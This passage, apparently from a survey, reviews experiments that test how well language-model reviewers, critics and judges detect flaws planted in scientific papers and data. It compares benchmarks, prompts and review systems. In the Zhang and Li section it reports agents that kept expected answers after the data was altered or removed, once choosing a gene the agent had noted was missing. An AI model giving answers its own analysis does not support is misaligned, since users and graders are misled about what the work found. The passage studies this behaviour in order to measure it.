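The generic prompt ranks above the guided one for three of the four models tested with both. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that the guidelines may distract the model, and that with Phi-4 the longer prompt may have pushed part of the paper outside the model's context window. But if each comparison were a coin flip, the generic prompt would still rank higher for at least three of the four models 31% of the time.

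The ranking is probably mostly noise. Because z uses an absolute value, it is above zero even for a reviewer that responds to neither kind of change, or one that rated the damaged papers higher. With 391 damaged and 540 harmless versions, a rough calculation gives an expected z of about 0.04 to 0.05 from chance alone, and the twelve real reviewers average 0.057. It also seems unlikely that Reviewer2, which uses the oldest and smallest model in the table, is the best judge of scientific logic among them.

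### What an average can hide

The reviewers may have noticed some of the planted flaws despite the null result. If a reviewer always lists about five weaknesses, a comment on the planted flaw may replace another comment on soundness. The number of soundness comments and the share of positive comments would then stay the same, and the score might not change either.

The chosen measures can also fail to detect a reviewer that notices flaws only some of the time. Suppose a reviewer names 27% of the planted flaws, adding one soundness comment each time, and its number of soundness comments otherwise varies by chance from one version of a paper to the next, with a standard deviation of two. The damaging edits then add 0.27 comments on average, and a sample of this size would give a significant result only about half the time, before any correction for multiple tests.

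However, twelve reviewers of that kind would be very unlikely to all go undetected unless their comments varied much more than this. The result is therefore evidence against frequent, clear reactions to the flaws, at least among these models, but weaker evidence against occasional ones. Fang and colleagues later searched reviews of 115 of these papers for the planted flaw itself, and the best existing system they tested identified 21% of the flaws. In 44% of a sample of conclusion edits that their own agent missed, the agent's working notes contained the flaw but its final review did not.

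The choice of measure may also explain part of a disagreement with earlier work. In a test by Zhang and Abernethy (2025), GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the errors. Dycke and Gurevych attribute the difference to the type of error, because a model can spot a mistake in a well-known formula by recalling the right version, without following an argument. That seems plausible, but counting named errors and measuring an average shift in tone could also give different results for the same set of reviews.

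The average shift in score is still informative for a feedback loop that follows the score. These reviewers showed no sign of reliably lowering their scores when the logic got worse.

### Whether the ideal reviewer is a fair check

A null result is convincing only if the experiment could have found an effect, so Dycke and Gurevych tested their measures on a simulated ideal reviewer. For each edited version of a paper, this reviewer paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's report on the original. If the version was damaged, the reviewer also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score by a random amount. All three measures easily detected the difference.

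This test rules out some serious problems, such as a comment classifier that can't recognise criticism of research logic. But it is lenient, because the ideal reviewer is far more consistent than any real one. Of the distinct comments in its reports on an original paper and a harmless version, 96% appeared in both. For the real reviewers that Dycke and Gurevych examined, the overlap ranged from 27% for DeepReviewer to 57% for GPT-4o-mini with the generic prompt.

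Since z divides by the variation after harmless edits, a reviewer can score higher just by writing more consistent reports. A real reviewer that reported every planted flaw but rewrote the rest of its report each time could score well below 1.702. A harder check would add the missing comment to a known share of the real reviewers' reports on the damaged versions, then find the smallest share that produces a significant result.

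Changing the spelling or moving the tables replaced around half of the comments in many reports. Some of this comes from random sampling in the two models trained on peer reviews, which ran at a temperature above zero, but the general-purpose models ran at zero. If a critic's comments change after a loop revises a draft, the change may have little to do with the revision.

### Noise in the edits

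About a tenth of the checked edits did not harm the paper's soundness. If that share holds for the whole dataset, it would shrink a real effect by about a tenth, far too little to erase a strong reaction. Edits that weren't minimal also changed other things, which should have made the damaged versions easier to tell from the originals.

The low agreement between annotators is more worrying. Many readers would accept "outperforms all existing models" as ordinary academic enthusiasm, so a reviewer that doesn't flag it may have noticed the claim and let it pass. Adding one exaggerated sentence to an already imperfect paper also doesn't make it much worse, so it would be odd for the reviewer's overall score to change much.

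The experiment doesn't settle how reviewers handle real papers, though Dycke and Gurevych argue that a reviewer that doesn't react under these controlled conditions will also fail on real ones. A planted flaw occupies two or three passages in an otherwise respectable paper, whereas a real flaw, such as a missing control group, can affect every result and come up repeatedly in the text. Large natural flaws may therefore be easier to notice than small artificial ones, though flaws that a skilled author has argued around could be harder.

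### Old models and new ones

The general-purpose models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and Reviewer2's underlying model is from 2023. Several were small or cheap even then. The reviewers were also given papers without appendices, and sometimes with the end cut off, because long inputs caused errors.

In 2026, Zubeldia and colleagues gave three frontier models the same one-sentence prompt, and the models' overall detection rates for planted errors differed by about 50 percentage points. Two open-weight models trained to write reviews detected almost nothing. Because critics available at the same time differ this much, twelve reviewers from mid-2025 can't represent those of late 2026. The design of the experiment on those twelve is still useful, and anyone can repeat it with a current model because the dataset and code are public.

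### Changing the data instead of the text

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, October 2026) used much newer models and broke the link between evidence and conclusion, this time by altering the data and keeping the question the same. Zhang and Li tested whether agents changed their answers, and whether the evaluators grading the agents rewarded them for doing so.

The main tasks were 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. An agent receives a question and the data files, runs its own analysis, and picks an answer. In one question, the agent must pick the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in tissue from a human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1.

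Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data for every question. The "null" version shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames identifiers, which should not affect the answer. The "withdrawal" version removes the evidence, here by deleting PECAM1 from the files. The "flip" version makes the data support a different option, here by swapping the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, in every cell. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect, so the experiment doesn't depend on annotators agreeing about what counts as damage.

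The agents often kept the original answer. Agents running on three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) were right 95% of the time with the original data, but also 83% of the time with no data. They followed the flipped evidence in only 61% of runs. After PECAM1 was deleted, Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

### Flip AUC

To test the evaluators, Zhang and Li compared runs on flipped data. Let r⁺ be a run whose answer follows the flip, r⁻ a run whose answer doesn't, and M(r) the score that an evaluator gives to a run. Then:

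flip AUC = P[M(r⁺) > M(r⁻)] + ½ P[M(r⁺) = M(r⁻)]

This is the probability that the evaluator scores a run that follows the changed evidence higher than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if the evaluator always scores the run that follows the evidence higher, 0.5 if it scores each kind higher equally often, and 0 if it always scores the run that follows the evidence lower.

The benchmark's official score had a flip AUC of 0.11. A low value is almost automatic, because the benchmark compares each answer with the original key and so gives no credit to an agent that follows the flip. The value isn't 0 because some agents switched to a third option and also scored zero, which counts as a tie.

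Under the standard prompt, the language-model judges Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had flip AUCs of 0.12 and 0.10, no better than the benchmark's simple comparison. Each judge read the question, the reference answer, a shortened record of the agent's analysis and the final answer. The record included the agent's code and its output, so the judges could often have seen that the data supported a different answer. The two judges agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between their overall scores.

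Zhang and Li gave the judges an outdated reference answer and did not tell them that the data had changed. Trusting the reference is a sensible default for a grader, but it meant that the judges' scores mainly measured agreement with the expected answer, even though the judges also had the analysis to assess.

### The grounding prompt

Zhang and Li then changed the judges' instructions but kept the same models and records of the analyses. They told the judges that matching the reference was not enough, and that an answer without support from the agent's own analysis must get a low score.

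| Evaluator | Flip AUC | Average score change after a null edit | Average score change after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Opus 5.5, standard prompt | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Opus 5.5, grounding prompt | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, standard prompt | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, grounding prompt | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The preference reversed for both judges, with little extra sensitivity to edits that should not matter. The models could therefore already check an answer against the analysis, but the standard prompt didn't get them to use that ability. The same could be true of some of the reviewer models in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment, which asked for a general review and never for a check of each claim against its evidence. The null result shows how those models behaved when writing reviews, and they may be capable of better.

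The improvement has limits. In one withdrawal case, the data no longer contained any samples of deep tooth decay, yet agents on three different systems still gave the expected answer about it. The Opus judge lowered their scores from 7 out of 10 to 3 under the grounding prompt, a large drop but not a complete rejection. Zhang and Li also had no human experts check the judges' scores, and the comparison in the table covers only 75 runs for each type of data.

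A high flip AUC also isn't the same as good scientific judgment. In another case, the flip moved the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. Sonnet 5 wrote that this data column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from its knowledge of biology. The Opus judge gave this run 6 out of 10 under the standard prompt and 2 under the grounding prompt. Many biologists would agree with Sonnet 5, since a labelling error is the most likely explanation.

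Zhang and Li respond that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also did little better on flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, following 67% of them. A good critic would have to distinguish an argued rejection of odd data from a silent one, and flip AUC doesn't measure that.

The judges also rated separately whether the agent's results supported its answer. Across all the Claude runs, withdrawal changed the Opus judge's support rating under the standard prompt by an average of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed its overall score by only 0.25. The judge often lowered its support rating when the evidence was missing but still gave a fairly good overall score.

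## Experiments that plant errors and count detections

Another way to test a critic is to plant a known error in a paper, ask for a review or a list of errors, and check whether the output names that error. A reviewer that names the error passes even if its score and number of comments stay the same. Dycke and Gurevych's averages would not show that detection.

Detection rates and review scores can give very different results. In an experiment in *PaperAnchor* (2026), three Claude models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed edited versions of 60 recent papers. When five numbers in the prose contradicted the rest of the paper, more than 90% of each model's reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values. About 10% of reviews of the clean papers contained such a value by coincidence. Yet the scores, out of 100, hardly fell. Even removing the experiments section and every table lowered the score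 by only about 6 points with Opus and 2.5 with Sonnet, and did not lower it with Haiku.

A feedback loop that acts on comments could correct those numbers, but one that keeps or rejects drafts by score would treat the damaged and clean papers almost alike. Quoting a wrong number is also weaker evidence of detection than objecting to it. The count includes numbers in a review's summary, where the reviewer may have repeated the error as fact.

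Language-model critics do change their verdicts when a flaw is severe enough. *SoundnessBench* (2026) planted severe methodological mismatches in 100 research proposals with high soundness ratings, and GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77.0% to 1.0%. But the model was still too lenient towards the subtler flaws that occur naturally in weak proposals.

In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer-science papers with one deliberate error each, and the model found the error in 7. With so few papers, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between about 30% and 77%. Their more durable finding is that models did poorly when asked to review the whole paper and better when asked specifically for errors. LimitGen, a 2025 benchmark, used 11 predefined kinds of limitation in language-processing papers, but some, such as a missing ablation, would not overturn a paper's conclusions.

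### Errors that invalidate a claim

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 713 pairs, each made up of a paper and a planted error that invalidates one of the paper's key claims. The papers come from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and some appear in two pairs. Xi and colleagues used recent papers so that the models were less likely to have memorised the originals.

GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro planted the errors by listing a paper's main falsifiable claims and then altering one or more passages to undermine each one. Under the instructions, each error had to be a core conceptual flaw that fitted its surroundings and that a reader could detect from the text alone.

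Only 7% of GPT-5's 9,154 planted errors and 39% of Gemini's 4,025 survived screening for the benchmark. The model that had planted an error first judged whether it was too easy. A fresh copy of the model, told that someone had broken a claim, then searched the paper for the remaining errors. Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found, which removed about half of those that had reached this stage.

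The benchmark therefore consists largely of errors that a strong model had already missed once, so its detection rates are lower than they would be for a random sample of the original errors. Similarly, in Litvak's test with the psychology papers, the models caught the first set of planted errors so easily that the test was useless, and it took several rounds of harder errors, many of them deletions, to make it usable. Because a detection rate depends on the difficulty of the errors as well as the ability of the critic, it is more informative for comparing critics on one benchmark than for estimating how many flaws a critic misses in general.

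### How FLAWS scores a location

Xi and colleagues then gave the finished PDFs to five models and asked them to find errors rather than write a review. Each model could return up to ten excerpts, most serious first, and no excerpt could be longer than the longest passage affected by the planted error. Without these limits, a model could get a perfect score by highlighting the whole paper.

An excerpt counts as a hit if it resembles any passage affected by the error. Let x be such a passage, y the model's excerpt, |x| and |y| their lengths in words, and L(x, y) the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The similarity is

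S(x, y) = 1 − L(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

and anything above 0.5 is a hit. The scorer also tries runs of whole sentences within each text, so quoting one sentence too many does no harm.

Suppose the planted error is the sentence "Writing a plan raises the agent's success rate by 27 points", which has 11 words. A critic that returns "a plan raises the success rate by 27 points" has dropped two words, so the similarity is 1 − 2/11 = 0.82. A critic that quotes "The agent could choose whether to write a plan before its first edit" gets 0, although this is the clue that undermines the claim. To reduce such misses, Xi and colleagues also accept an excerpt if a judge model matches it to the error.

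| Model | Error among the top 3 excerpts | Error among the top 10 excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 ranked about half of its detections fourth or lower, so a writing system that acted only on the three most serious complaints would ignore them.

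In a manual check of 59 errors planted by each model, 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's were valid. The automatic scoring agreed fairly well with human judgment. Pairs of annotators judged whether the critics had found the planted errors. Where both annotators agreed, 91% of the detections counted by the scorer were correct, and it counted 98% of the real detections.

The comparison between models is less reliable, because the filter removed errors that the planting model could find. Gemini planted 448 of the 713 errors, which probably hurt its result, but it still came last when Xi and colleagues adjusted the ranking to limit such effects. All five models date from 2025. The researchers first tried an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it often detected no errors, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead.

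### Contradictions near and far from the main claim

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted plain contradictions in papers and recorded how central each one was. A model turned each paper into a graph whose nodes include claims, evidence and methods. A node's distance is the number of steps to the nearest main claim, so main claims have distance 0. For each distance, the researchers contradicted one node in a separate copy of the paper. Their Contradiction Benchmark has 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences.

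Unlike Xi and colleagues, they asked for ordinary reviews. Each system reviewed every paper several times, usually four, and a contradiction counted as found if any review identified it. Their own system reads the main text in three passes, first for an outline, then in detail, and finally to write the review. Running on Claude Sonnet 4, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions of main claims, about four times as many as the best of three earlier review systems.

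The earlier systems ran on OpenAI models, so part of this lead came from the choice of model. One earlier system's detection rate rose considerably when the researchers switched it to Claude Sonnet 4, but their own system still did much better.

For every system, detection generally fell as the distance grew. Teo and colleagues take this as a sign that distance measures severity well, but repetition may be a simpler explanation. A paper usually repeats its main claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an error that contradicts that claim conflicts with several passages, while an error that contradicts an implementation detail may conflict with only one. The critic therefore has more chances to catch the first error, whether or not it understands which one matters more.

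OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had identified the contradiction. It almost never reported a detection on unmodified papers, but it recognised only 86.8% of the real detections in a test. If it missed the same share throughout, a measured rate of 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 81%.

The experiment could also overstate how well critics detect contradictions. Human raters looked at 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% did not flow coherently from sentence to sentence, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A critic might notice an awkward transition and find the contradiction that way. A writing system that polishes its prose would leave fewer such transitions.

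### Harsh verdicts on published papers

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found models that were severe critics but still missed planted flaws, so a low detection rate does not necessarily mean that a critic is too lenient.

The test used 200 articles published in 2026 in 20 leading journals of general science, life science and medicine, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models, two proprietary and two open-weight, each reviewed every article. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. In versions of the same articles that each contained one planted methodological or statistical flaw specific to the article's field, the models detected 17.0% to 60.5% of the flaws.

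The 75.6% is an average over four models that differed widely. The most lenient recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and the harshest for all of them, so the other two averaged 92.5%. All four read the same articles, so the verdict depended heavily on the model.

Some of the harshness may be justified, since good journals routinely ask for major revisions and published articles contain real mistakes. But a model that recommends major revision for all 200 undamaged articles cannot recommend it more often for damaged ones. Its verdict therefore doesn't help a writing system identify weak drafts, although its comments still might.

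Discernment is the difference between how a critic treats flawed and sound work, so a critic that is harsh on both shows little of it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B said that almost all the articles it was asked about, from eight journals, contained "clear errors". GPT-OSS 120B said the same of more than 90% of the articles in six of those journals. A check of 30 articles found two plausible cases of error, both too complex for the researchers to be sure about.

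Harshness can also inflate a detection rate. Suppose a critic has 40 stock complaints that suit almost any paper, and the planted flaw matches one of them. If the critic picks ten complaints at random, it names the flaw 25% of the time without reading the paper. If it picks 20, it names the flaw half the time. This strategy could produce most of the range of detection rates that Hamroun measured, but that doesn't mean that any of the four models used it.

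The number of comments therefore matters. Litvak's best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors in the ten psychology papers and wrote 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Without reasoning, it caught 66 and wrote 704 comments. Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking caught only 52 errors but wrote far fewer comments, 227. Of these, 23% identified a planted error, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort and 9% without reasoning. The remaining comments may well be correct, because the original papers had flaws of their own.

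One remedy is to also give the critic the undamaged paper and count how often it names the "flaw" anyway. This happened in about 10% of reviews in the *PaperAnchor* experiment. Subtracting that baseline from the detection rate gives a fairer estimate of how often the critic noticed the planted error.

### Errors that nobody planted

Testing critics on real errors avoids the artificial joins that planted errors can leave in the text, and researchers don't have to decide how hard to make the test. But detections are harder to score, because often nobody has written down exactly what is wrong.

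For the SPOT benchmark (2025), Son and colleagues had people annotate 91 errors in 83 papers. They started from papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a preprint repository, and from discussions on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. Xi and colleagues call the resulting labels definitive but expensive to produce, and note that PubPeer complaints can rest on a misunderstanding.

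Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, also used withdrawn papers, and treated the comments their authors wrote when withdrawing them as the correct answers. Many of these comments are vague. Of the models they tested, o3 was best at finding the problem.

Teo and colleagues ran their four review systems on the same test set. They scored each review twice, first requiring an exact match with the withdrawal comment and then accepting a similar concern.

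| Review system | Exact match | Similar concern |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| AI Reviewer | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| LLM-Review | 2.4% | 5.2% |

The system that caught more than 70% of contradicted main claims found, at best, about a quarter of these real problems. This suggests that planted errors may be a poor guide to real ones, but the difference in field could also explain some of the gap. Most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the review systems were designed for machine learning.

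The vague answers cause problems whether they are counted as detections or as misses. One author withdrew a paper "due to a flaw in Lemma 9". According to the review, the proof of a theorem rested on Lemmas 7 and 9, whose correctness was "not convincingly established". Strict scoring counted this as a miss, which seems unfair because the review named the flawed lemma. But the review did not say what was wrong with the lemma, and a reviewer that doubts every lemma would have done equally well.

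The instructions probably matter here too. Zhang and Abernethy asked their models directly to find errors, while these four systems wrote general reviews, the kind of task Liu and Shah's models had done worse on.

Real errors aren't always harder to detect than planted ones. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) examines a gesture-recognition study that reported near-perfect accuracy but apparently had the same people in its training and test data. Every model tested identified the problem from the published paper. However, this is a single case, and leakage between training and test data is one of the best-known mistakes in machine learning.

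Collections of real errors also include only errors that somebody noticed. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in published papers, so we could not calculate what share of all errors a critic misses even if we knew its exact detection rate for each kind.

### Recall, calculation, cross-checking and inference

The planted errors also differ in the skill that they demand. A few changes to the invented passage about planning show how:

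- If it gave the success rate for 115 of 160 runs as 82%, the critic would need *calculation*.
- If Table 2 gave a different rate from the text, the critic would need *cross-checking*, which means comparing two places in the paper.
- If it used a statistical test that is known to be wrong for this kind of data, the critic would need *recall* of good practice.
- The actual fault takes *inference*. The critic has to see that the same results could occur if the conclusion were false.

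Most experiments mix these skills, so the sorting below is approximate.

| Planted errors | Skill they mostly test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard faults in clinical trials (Gomenyuk) | Recall | 15 models, 2026 | 53% to 99% detected |
| Five contradictory numbers (*PaperAnchor*) | Cross-checking | Three Claude models, 2026 | Over 90% of reviews quote at least one |
| Contradicted main claims (Teo and colleagues) | Cross-checking | Claude Sonnet 4 | Over 70% detected |
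| Field-specific flaws in methods or statistics (Hamroun) | Recall, calculation and inference | Four models, 2026 | 17.0% to 60.5% detected |
| Errors that invalidate a claim, easy ones removed (Xi and colleagues) | Cross-checking and inference | Five models, 2025 | 19.8% to 39.1% detected |

A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California reported the clinical-trial result in an October 2026 preprint, which Slava Gomenyuk (2026) described in the Russian science magazine N + 1. The team tested 15 models on papers with 14 types of methodological error. To reduce the chance that models had memorised the answers, the team put the same types of error into trials published in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 detected 99% of the serious errors, GPT-6.1 Sol 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. Two other Claude models scored the responses, but they used a fixed answer key, which left little room for favouritism.

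These are by far the highest rates in the table, and they rule out the general claim that model critics can't detect bad methodology. The biologist Heng Li accepts that finding errors is a strength of AI, but objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) that the test has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences. The 14 error types are also textbook faults, and appear to include biased allocation of patients to groups, which a critic can recognise by name.

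That helps with the planning passage, which has essentially the same fault, since the agent allocated its own runs. A strong current critic would probably catch it. Faults are harder to catch when the rival explanation is specific to one study and has no familiar name, because the critic has to work it out.

Hamroun's results suggest that this is harder. Both experiments appeared in October 2026 and planted methodological flaws, but Hamroun fitted the flaws to each article's field, and the best of the four models missed about 40% of them. The experiments also used different models and instructions, so the type of flaw may explain only part of the difference in results.

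None of these experiments gives a detection rate for errors of inference alone. The closest figure is the 27% that Fang and colleagues' small agent reached on Dycke and Gurevych's damaged papers, but that set also includes altered numbers, which a critic can catch by cross-checking.

Inference is underrepresented partly because it is hard to score. Zubeldia and colleagues leave missing controls and interpretive judgment out of their benchmark because these generally have no clear right answer. *Tampered ML* (2026) avoids this problem by changing one methodological choice in an experiment proposal and testing whether a model can judge the consequence, with the original proposal as the standard.

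Litvak also compares error types within a single system, which avoids the differences between models. Refine.ink, a commercial review tool, was among the best at finding statistical errors and internal inconsistencies but among the worst on causal inference and generalisability. Each of these rankings is based on only a few errors, because the 100 errors were spread over many categories.

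## Tests of specialised critique modules

Story2Proposal suggests specialised critique modules as a remedy for missed flaws but does not test them. A module could help by making a critic run a check it would otherwise skip, or by supplying something the critic lacks, such as the text of a cited paper. But a system with several modules also uses more models and calls them more often than a plain prompt does. A higher detection rate is therefore weak evidence for the modules unless the comparison separates their effect from that of the extra models and calls.

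Zubeldia and colleagues come closest to separating them. They compared Skepthical, their own review system with four modules, with eleven other reviewers.

### Skepthical's four modules

Skepthical runs its modules in parallel and merges their findings into one review.

The *citations* module picks the most important statements that rely on other papers, one per 10,000 characters and at most ten. It downloads the cited papers, and a model compares each statement with the paper it cites. A second pass looks for up to three more statements that seem suspicious.

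The *numerics* module asks two models from different companies to list numbers that should agree, and keeps only the items on both lists. A third model rereads each passage without seeing the reported number, which catches misreadings. Python code then checks the arithmetic, for example by adding up a table column and comparing the result with the printed total.

The *mathematics* module extracts the central equations and tests them with computer algebra and a unit checker. A model also compares standard formulas with their accepted forms, because a derivation can be consistent and still start from a wrong equation.

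The *general issues* module covers everything else, including reasoning, and uses no supporting software. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the paper with the same checklist, GPT-5.1 merges their reports, and GPT-5.4 reads the paper without a checklist. The problems on the checklist include sweeping generalisations and references to evidence that the paper doesn't contain.

In the invented passage about planning, the numerics module could confirm that 115 of 160 is 72%, and the citations and mathematics modules would have nothing to check. Only the general issues module could flag the causal claim.

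### The planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics preprints from April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from July 2026, none longer than 20 pages. A language model planted four types of error in them, matching Skepthical's modules, at three levels of severity. A subtle citation error slightly changes a quoted value, a clear one may drop a condition from the cited result, and a blatant one may reverse the cited conclusion.

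Each paper had an unedited copy and three damaged copies, and each damaged copy contained one error of every type. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total instead of 360.

Skepthical's competitors included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and fetch papers. Each ran once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with Skepthical's full instructions, combined into a single prompt. The other three competitors were publicly available AI reviewers, and the best of these detected 40.7% of the astrophysics errors.

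Three models judged whether each review named each error. One of the researchers independently judged the 132 cases from one paper, without first seeing the models' decisions, and agreed with them in 127. In the other five, the models had counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly high.

### Skepthical against a single model

In astrophysics, Skepthical detected 70.6% of the errors, significantly more than GPT-5.5 with the full instructions, which detected 61.3%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 detected 81.1% and Skepthical 76.7%, but the difference was not significant.

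The full instructions are 5,946 words long. Zubeldia and colleagues also wrote a shorter prompt of 471 words, which names the four kinds of error and gives a brief example of each. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 detected 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, reducing Skepthical's lead to 1.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

| Reviewer | Field | One-sentence prompt | Concise prompt | Full instructions |
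|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics | – | – | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
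| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | Machine learning | 34.4% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | Machine learning | – | – | 76.7% |

### Model, prompt, tools and enforced steps

The choice of model mattered most. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro in both fields.

The prompt came next, and most of its benefit was from naming the kinds of error to look for. The concise prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection by 16 points in astrophysics and 22 in machine learning. The remaining 5,500 words of instructions helped Gemini considerably in astrophysics, but GPT-5.5 did worse there with the full prompt than with the concise one.

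Tools helped only when the prompt got the agent to use them. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so its results can be compared directly with those of a single call to that model. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code did significantly worse than the single call in both fields. In the astrophysics runs, it read the paper and replied without writing any multi-line scripts. With the full instructions, it wrote 21 such scripts and gained 12 points on numerical errors and 16 on mathematical ones. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations and numbers to check, the tools made no significant difference.

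The citation results show the effect of making a step mandatory. Skepthical has to download the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them, but it never did so in the astrophysics records, even with the full instructions. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors and Claude Code caught 26.7%. In machine learning, where the models can already recall more of the literature, Skepthical caught 53.3% and Claude Code caught 60.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

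Enforcement probably explains much of the gap in citations between Skepthical and Claude Code, because an agent that never opens the cited papers can't benefit from their contents. But the choice of models may also contribute, since Skepthical uses models from three companies and Claude Code uses models from one.

### What each module caught

In astrophysics, Skepthical did better than GPT-5.5 with the concise prompt on citations and general issues and worse on calculation and algebra, even though it has modules for both:

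| Error type (astrophysics) | Skepthical | Claude Code, full instructions | GPT-5.5, full instructions | GPT-5.5, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% | 26.7% | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Numerics | 80.0% | 91.1% | 79.5% | 88.9% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 71.4% | 75.6% | 90.5% |
| General issues | 82.2% | 55.6% | 72.7% | 68.9% |

Zubeldia and colleagues used Claude to find which part of Skepthical's astrophysics reviews contained each detection. The numerics module's report identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the reviews caught, and the citations module's report identified 11 of 21. The mathematics module's report identified only 7 of 31 mathematical errors. Most of the rest came from the general issues module, whose models read the whole paper.

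When the citations and numerics modules missed an error, it was usually because they had not selected the faulty statement for checking. This is a basic weakness of checking only a sample of claims. Even a module that compares claims with the cited paper perfectly will miss an error outside the dozen or so claims it selects.

The tracing doesn't show whether another part of the system would have caught the same errors without a given module. Zubeldia and colleagues did not rerun Skepthical with modules removed.

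The lead on general issues is the most relevant to weak reasoning, but it came from the least specialised module, in which several models read the whole paper. Models from different companies miss partly different errors, so the gain may come from combining models and have little to do with specialisation.

### The missing kind of error

The benchmark's most important limit for the question of weak reasoning is that it does not cover missing controls, the adequacy of experiments or interpretive judgement. The fault in the planning passage is of this kind. Skepthical's 70.6% rate covers miscited papers, wrong numbers, wrong equations and internal contradictions. Its rate for unsupported inferences could be much higher or lower.

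Some of the planted general issues come close to weak scientific reasoning. In an astrophysics paper about one kind of binary system, the model added a claim that turbulence would dominate the orbits of all such compact binaries, "regardless of the mass ratio or turbulence source". To catch this, a critic has to compare the scope of the claim with that of the study. But the same severity level includes plain contradictions between the abstract and the body, and Zubeldia and colleagues don't give a separate detection rate for over-claiming.

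Severity labels can also be misleading, as the general issues show. In machine learning, the nine more capable reviewers detected an average of 71% of subtle errors, 45% of clear ones and 81% of blatant ones. The subtle errors included typos and repeated words, while the clear ones included results that don't match the methods and references to nonexistent evidence, such as a check the paper never reported.

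### How many complaints were wrong

Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 unedited astrophysics papers, and the judges found three of the complaints (2.8%) clearly false. In machine learning, they found four of 99 complaints (4.0%) clearly false.

The figure that Zubeldia and colleagues call a false-positive rate is the share of complaints that are wrong (the false share of flags), not the false-alarm rate. A critic that made seven correct but minor complaints about every paper would have a false share of flags of zero, yet a writing system that rejected any draft with a complaint would reject every draft.

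The share of a critic's complaints that are false can rise even when it makes fewer false complaints. On the machine-learning papers, the full instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9, but its total complaints fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9.2% to 13.0%.

Skepthical's low share of false complaints still counts in its favour. GPT-5.5 with the concise prompt nearly matched Skepthical's detection rate in astrophysics, but 17.1% of GPT-5.5's complaints were false. Most of the extra false complaints under the concise prompt concerned mathematics, the least reliable category overall. Among the frontier systems, the judges rejected 30% of the mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues.

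This comparison may favour Skepthical, however, because the researchers used its own mathematics module to decide which mathematical complaints were false. That module's complaints had already passed the same kind of check before they reached Skepthical's review.

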